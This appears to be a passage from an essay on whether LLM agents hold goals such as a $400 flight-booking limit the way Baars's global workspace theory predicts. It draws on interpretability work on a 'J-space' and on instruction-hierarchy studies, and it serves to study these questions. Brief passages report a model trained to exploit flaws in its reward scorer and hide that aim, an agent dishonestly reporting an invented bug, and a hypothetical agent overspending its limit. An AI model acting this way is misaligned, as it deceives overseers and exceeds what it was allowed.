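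Menon and colleagues set up this kind of conflict in the investment simulation by asking for profit in the system prompt and for low emissions in a user message immediately afterwards, with no other pressures. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. Menon and colleagues suggest that the models that followed the user may have been trying to please the user, or may have suspected a test and wanted to seem adaptable.

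Either explanation could describe a trained higher goal, but inferring that goal from which instruction wins is circular. Developers can avoid this by changing the ranking before they test which instruction wins. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to give system instructions priority over users' instructions. An experimenter could use such training to change the flight agent's supposed higher goal, predict that the agent will keep to its limit when a customer objects, and check whether it does. The training doesn't always produce a firm ranking, though. In 2025 Yilin Geng and colleagues tested six models on simple formatting conflicts and found that they didn't reliably put system instructions first.

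Qwen3-235B usually followed the system prompt over a direct request from the user, yet it also followed the example of an agent that was drifting from its goal. If a single ranking of goals controlled its behaviour, a goal strong enough to override a direct request should also have overridden a bad example. Baars's hierarchy has the same weakness, because a goal's rank doesn't determine its strength.

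### Looking for the limit inside the model

To find the state that a prompt produces, researchers have to look inside the model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every token it holds a long list of numbers, which each layer adjusts, and the numbers at the last layer determine the next token. In July 2026, a group at Anthropic published a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at any point. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in a middle layer would affect the last layer, at the same token and later ones. They then averaged this over a thousand passages:

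J = average of (change in the last layer ÷ change in the middle layer).

J is a matrix, and each layer has its own. Multiplying the model's current activity by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words that such activity tends to make the model say, though it may never say them in this case. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these words can account for. It makes up no more than a tenth of the variation in activity.

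The J-space seems to carry the steps of silent reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared there before the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this gave the predicted answer on 70% of fifty questions. The J-space also holds fairly little. As the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time.

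The J-space is small and widely available, like Baars's workspace, but it has no clearly separate processors around it, and its contents don't circulate in loops. It doesn't have to keep a goal active, because the model can retrieve its earlier internal states through attention, the mechanism that lets it use previous parts of the text. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

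Their result on line length comes closest to a hidden goal context. The model continued a passage with lines of similar width and broke its new lines in about the right place. Numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-space, and replacing any number in the forties with one in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the model had to state the width of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. A constraint can evidently guide the output from outside the J-space and enter it only when the task requires it. But the model had presumably learned to break lines from a lot of text. A $400 limit is new, and Baars would expect a new goal to need the workspace.

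A word's presence in the J-space doesn't show that the model is using it. While the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in the J-space, but replacing it with "French" didn't change the language the model wrote in. The same replacement did affect the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. Merely mentioning a concept can put it in the J-space, so the number 400, the spending limit, might be there throughout the booking just because it is in the prompt.

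Some evidence suggests that violations appear in the J-space. Experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet the model argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. In Baars's terms, an objection reached the workspace but did not stop the action. If the flight agent behaved the same way, it would register that $410 was over the limit and still pay it.

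A model may need the workspace more to hold back a likely response than to produce it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes an experiment in which a passage implied a country, such as France, and the model had to either name it or avoid naming it. Removing the country from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected naming, but it made the model fail to avoid the name about five times as often. Following "Never spend over $400" also requires restraint, so it may depend on the J-space in a way that following "find the cheapest flight" doesn't.

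Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents of the J-space may be best understood as a single "context" in Baars's sense. This use of the term is surprising, because Baars places contexts outside the workspace. If Dehaene and Naccache mean that the J-space usually holds one coherent state of mind, the limit, the fare and the airline might all belong to that state. In that case, finding the limit in the J-space wouldn't show that it was competing with the fare for a place.

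The findings on trained dispositions are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain, when interrupted during a task, which ethical principles applied to the task, but they did not directly train it to do the task. In a test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training, and removing the new ethical words from the J-space raised it to 0.22. This fits Baars's theory quite well, because a lasting disposition brought relevant ideas into the workspace, and those ideas then changed what the model did.

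Another model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when it was asked what 17 times 23 is. In Baars's theory, a higher goal should usually stay in the background during a task like that. But the experimenters didn't remove the words to see whether they affected the answer, so they may have had no effect.

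### What the model does with the limit

Even if changing the limit in the J-space changed the booking, this wouldn't show how the change had its effect. The J-space might carry the limit, which the rest of the model then applies to the fares, or it might carry a decision that the model had already made elsewhere. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart. The method is to insert a message from one run of a network into another run, choosing the two runs so that each explanation predicts a different answer.

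In their example, one part of a network has information about who holds a football, and another part has information about where each person is. In the first run, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second run, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. The experimenters move the message about the holder from the second run into the first and ask where the ball is. If the message has no effect, the network will output "room". If the network passes on a finished answer from the second run, it will output "kitchen". If it combines the name "Bill" with the first run's information about places, it will output "hospital".

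Four small networks with a built-in workspace gave the combined answer in 97% of cases with an inserted message and 0.4% without it. Other networks with a workspace passed on finished answers or barely used the workspace. In one pair that differed only in training data, one network combined the information and the other passed on the answer. Having a workspace therefore doesn't determine how a network uses it.

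Removing a message can also be misleading. He and Wu trained two networks with a second route between their parts. With the workspace shut down, the networks gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512, because the other route could take over. But an inserted message produced the combined answer in 76 and 134 cases, so the networks did use the workspace when it was available. Similarly, if an agent still respected its limit after someone removed the number from its J-space, the number there might still have influenced its behavior before the removal.

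He and Wu tested their method mainly on these small networks. They also tried it on one known connection in a larger language model, where it raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They name workspace-like representations in large models as the next target, but they haven't tested the J-space.

The method could be adapted to the flight agent. In the first run, the limit is $400 and the cheapest refundable fare is $350. In the second, the limit is $300 and the cheapest refundable fare is $280, on another airline. The experimenter moves the J-space contents that represent the limit from the second run into the first.

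| What the agent does with the inserted contents | Result |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | It books the $350 flight |
| Passes on the decision from the second run | It tries to book the $280 flight, which isn't among its options |
| Applies the $300 limit to its own fares | It books nothing |

If the agent books nothing, the limit is working as broadcast content. The experimenter should then repeat the test with the rest of the model's activity, leaving the J-space unchanged. If the agent again books nothing, a limit outside the workspace is also guiding it, as a goal context would.

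The experimenter would need to hold the J-space fixed because activity outside it can otherwise put the limit back into it. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar division with questions like the one about the spider. Changing the activity outside the J-space altered the answer in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed. The experimenter would also have to stop the model from retrieving the $400 limit from the original prompt.

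### When the limit should appear

If the limit works as a goal context, it should guide the agent from outside the J-space while the fares are acceptable, and enter the J-space when the bag fee takes the price to $410. But a model that merely looked up the limit in the prompt whenever a price seemed high would show the same pattern. So the limit counts as a goal context only if it also affects what the agent does before any fare exceeds it. For instance, the agent might set a maximum price when it begins its search, or avoid opening the $430 fare.

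| Where the limit is | During the search | When the fee takes the price to $410 |
|---|---|---|
| In a hidden goal context | It affects the search from outside the J-space | It enters the J-space |
| In the workspace throughout | It affects the search through the J-space | It is already there |
| In a note that the model consults when necessary | It has no effect until the model consults the prompt | The model retrieves it from the prompt |

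The experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing 400 to 600 in the J-space during the search. The agent should start considering more expensive flights if the limit is in the workspace throughout, but its search should stay the same if the limit is in a hidden goal context. To test for a note, the experimenter could block the model's access to the prompt after the first few steps and make sure the agent hadn't copied the limit into its later text. An agent that still stopped at $410 would be relying on something that persisted after it lost access to the prompt.

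An existing result suggests that the limit may be active in the workspace even when no fare exceeds it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. "Unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in the J-space after the overdose, but "safe" and "maximum" appeared after the ordinary dose. The model seems to have checked both amounts against a standard. The flight agent might likewise check every fare, with something like "affordable" appearing at $350. Its limit would then be part of a routine check in the workspace, whereas Baars expects a goal context to stay unnoticed until something goes wrong.

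Failing to find the limit in the J-space would be harder to interpret, because the method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. The model might represent "too expensive for this customer" in a form that the method misses. The experimenter should also ask the agent what its limit is. If the number doesn't appear in the J-space even as the agent prepares to answer, its absence during the search isn't evidence that the limit was inactive then.
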